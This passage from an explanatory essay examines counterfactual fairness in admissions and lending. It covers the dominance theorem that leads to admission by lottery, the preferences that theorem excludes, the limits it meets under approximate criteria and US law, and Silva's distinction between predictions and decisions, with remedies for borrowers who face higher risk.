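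A second theorem explains the lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues give the example of majority applicants with a test score of 95 who, had they belonged to the minority, might have scored 80, 85 or 90. Counterfactual fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people this applicant might have been in the other group. For applicants with the highest chance, that average can equal the maximum only if all of those people have the maximum chance too. If any score could have turned into any other, all applicants must therefore have the same chance. If the college also considered age, which race does not affect, it could choose by age but still not by test score.

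The result depends on the correlation between the two potential scores, the same unobservable correlation at issue in the dispute over demographic parity. If race shifts every score by the same amount, the correlation is perfect, and a college can use test scores by setting cutoffs that differ by that amount. If the correlation is lower, only a lottery satisfies counterfactual fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues think constant effects are rare.

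The conflict with Kusner and colleagues arises partly because their predictors may depend on a person's background factors, while the college in the theorem can use only the record. A real college has the same limit and can only estimate the background factors from what it sees.

### What the class of preferences leaves out

"Every decision-maker" in the theorem means everyone who judges a policy only by adding up the values of the people admitted. This excludes anyone who thinks it wrong for race to affect admission, whatever the results. Such a person might also object to the lender in Popoola and Sheppard's example, which approves men and women at equal rates but judges men mainly by credit score and women mainly by employment history. Popoola and Sheppard consider this unfair even when the outcomes are equal, but a decision-maker in the theorem's class would see no difference between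 two lenders that approve the same people.

The class also excludes people who want some minimum number of students from each group but care little about diversity beyond that, because the value they place on admitting one student depends on who else is admitted. It also requires decision-makers to agree on how to compare applicants within each group. If the groups are defined by race alone, a decision-maker who gives extra weight to Black women over Black men falls outside the class when the others do not give that extra weight. Defining the groups by both race and gender would include that person.

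These omissions weaken the claim that nobody could prefer a causally fair policy, but they don't affect the result about lotteries, which assumes nothing about preferences. In the simulated college, someone who values counterfactual fairness for its own sake would still have to accept admission by lottery or settle for an approximate version of the criterion.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) extends the critique to more criteria and says that it also applies in spirit to approximate requirements. The proof is less convincing for approximate requirements, because it depends on exact equality being a coincidence. If admission rates are allowed to differ by a few percentage points, cutoffs that no decision-maker would want to change could satisfy counterfactual equalized odds.

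The better policy may also be illegal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, although colleges may consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. An American college therefore could not set separate cutoffs by race. The ruling is only a partial defense of counterfactual fairness, which can also require a decision-maker to use race.

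The theorem also does not cover every causal approach. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) uses the same admissions example to test a measure based on how decisions affect people's lives. Many policies that no alternative dominates can achieve a perfect score on that measure.

### Predictions, decisions and the cost of failure

Silva separates predictions from decisions and admits that the original paper sometimes confused the two. A college could use a counterfactually fair prediction of first-year grades and then allocate places with other goals in mind, such as admitting a minimum number of students from poor families. The dominance theorem applies to the final decisions, so it does not rule this out. But the final decisions may no longer be counterfactually fair, and the criterion becomes one input into admissions instead of a test the policy has to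 pass.

Another objection, which Silva considers better motivated than the technical ones, is that a counterfactually fair decision can harm the person it is meant to help. Suppose prejudice among local customers makes a Black owner's business more likely to fail. A counterfactually fair prediction takes into account how the business would do if the owner were white, but the actual risk of default is unchanged, so a loan approved on that basis could leave the owner in debt. The same worry applies to a student admitted to a demanding program after a poor education.

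His answer is that lenders and colleges should not treat the likely failure as inevitable or leave the applicant to bear most of the consequences. They could still use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases. For the rest, he suggests public or charitable funds to cover part of a borrower's losses, tax incentives for banks, and quick transfers for students who would do better in another program. A bank that adopted counterfactual fairness without such support would make riskier loans to the people least able to afford a default.
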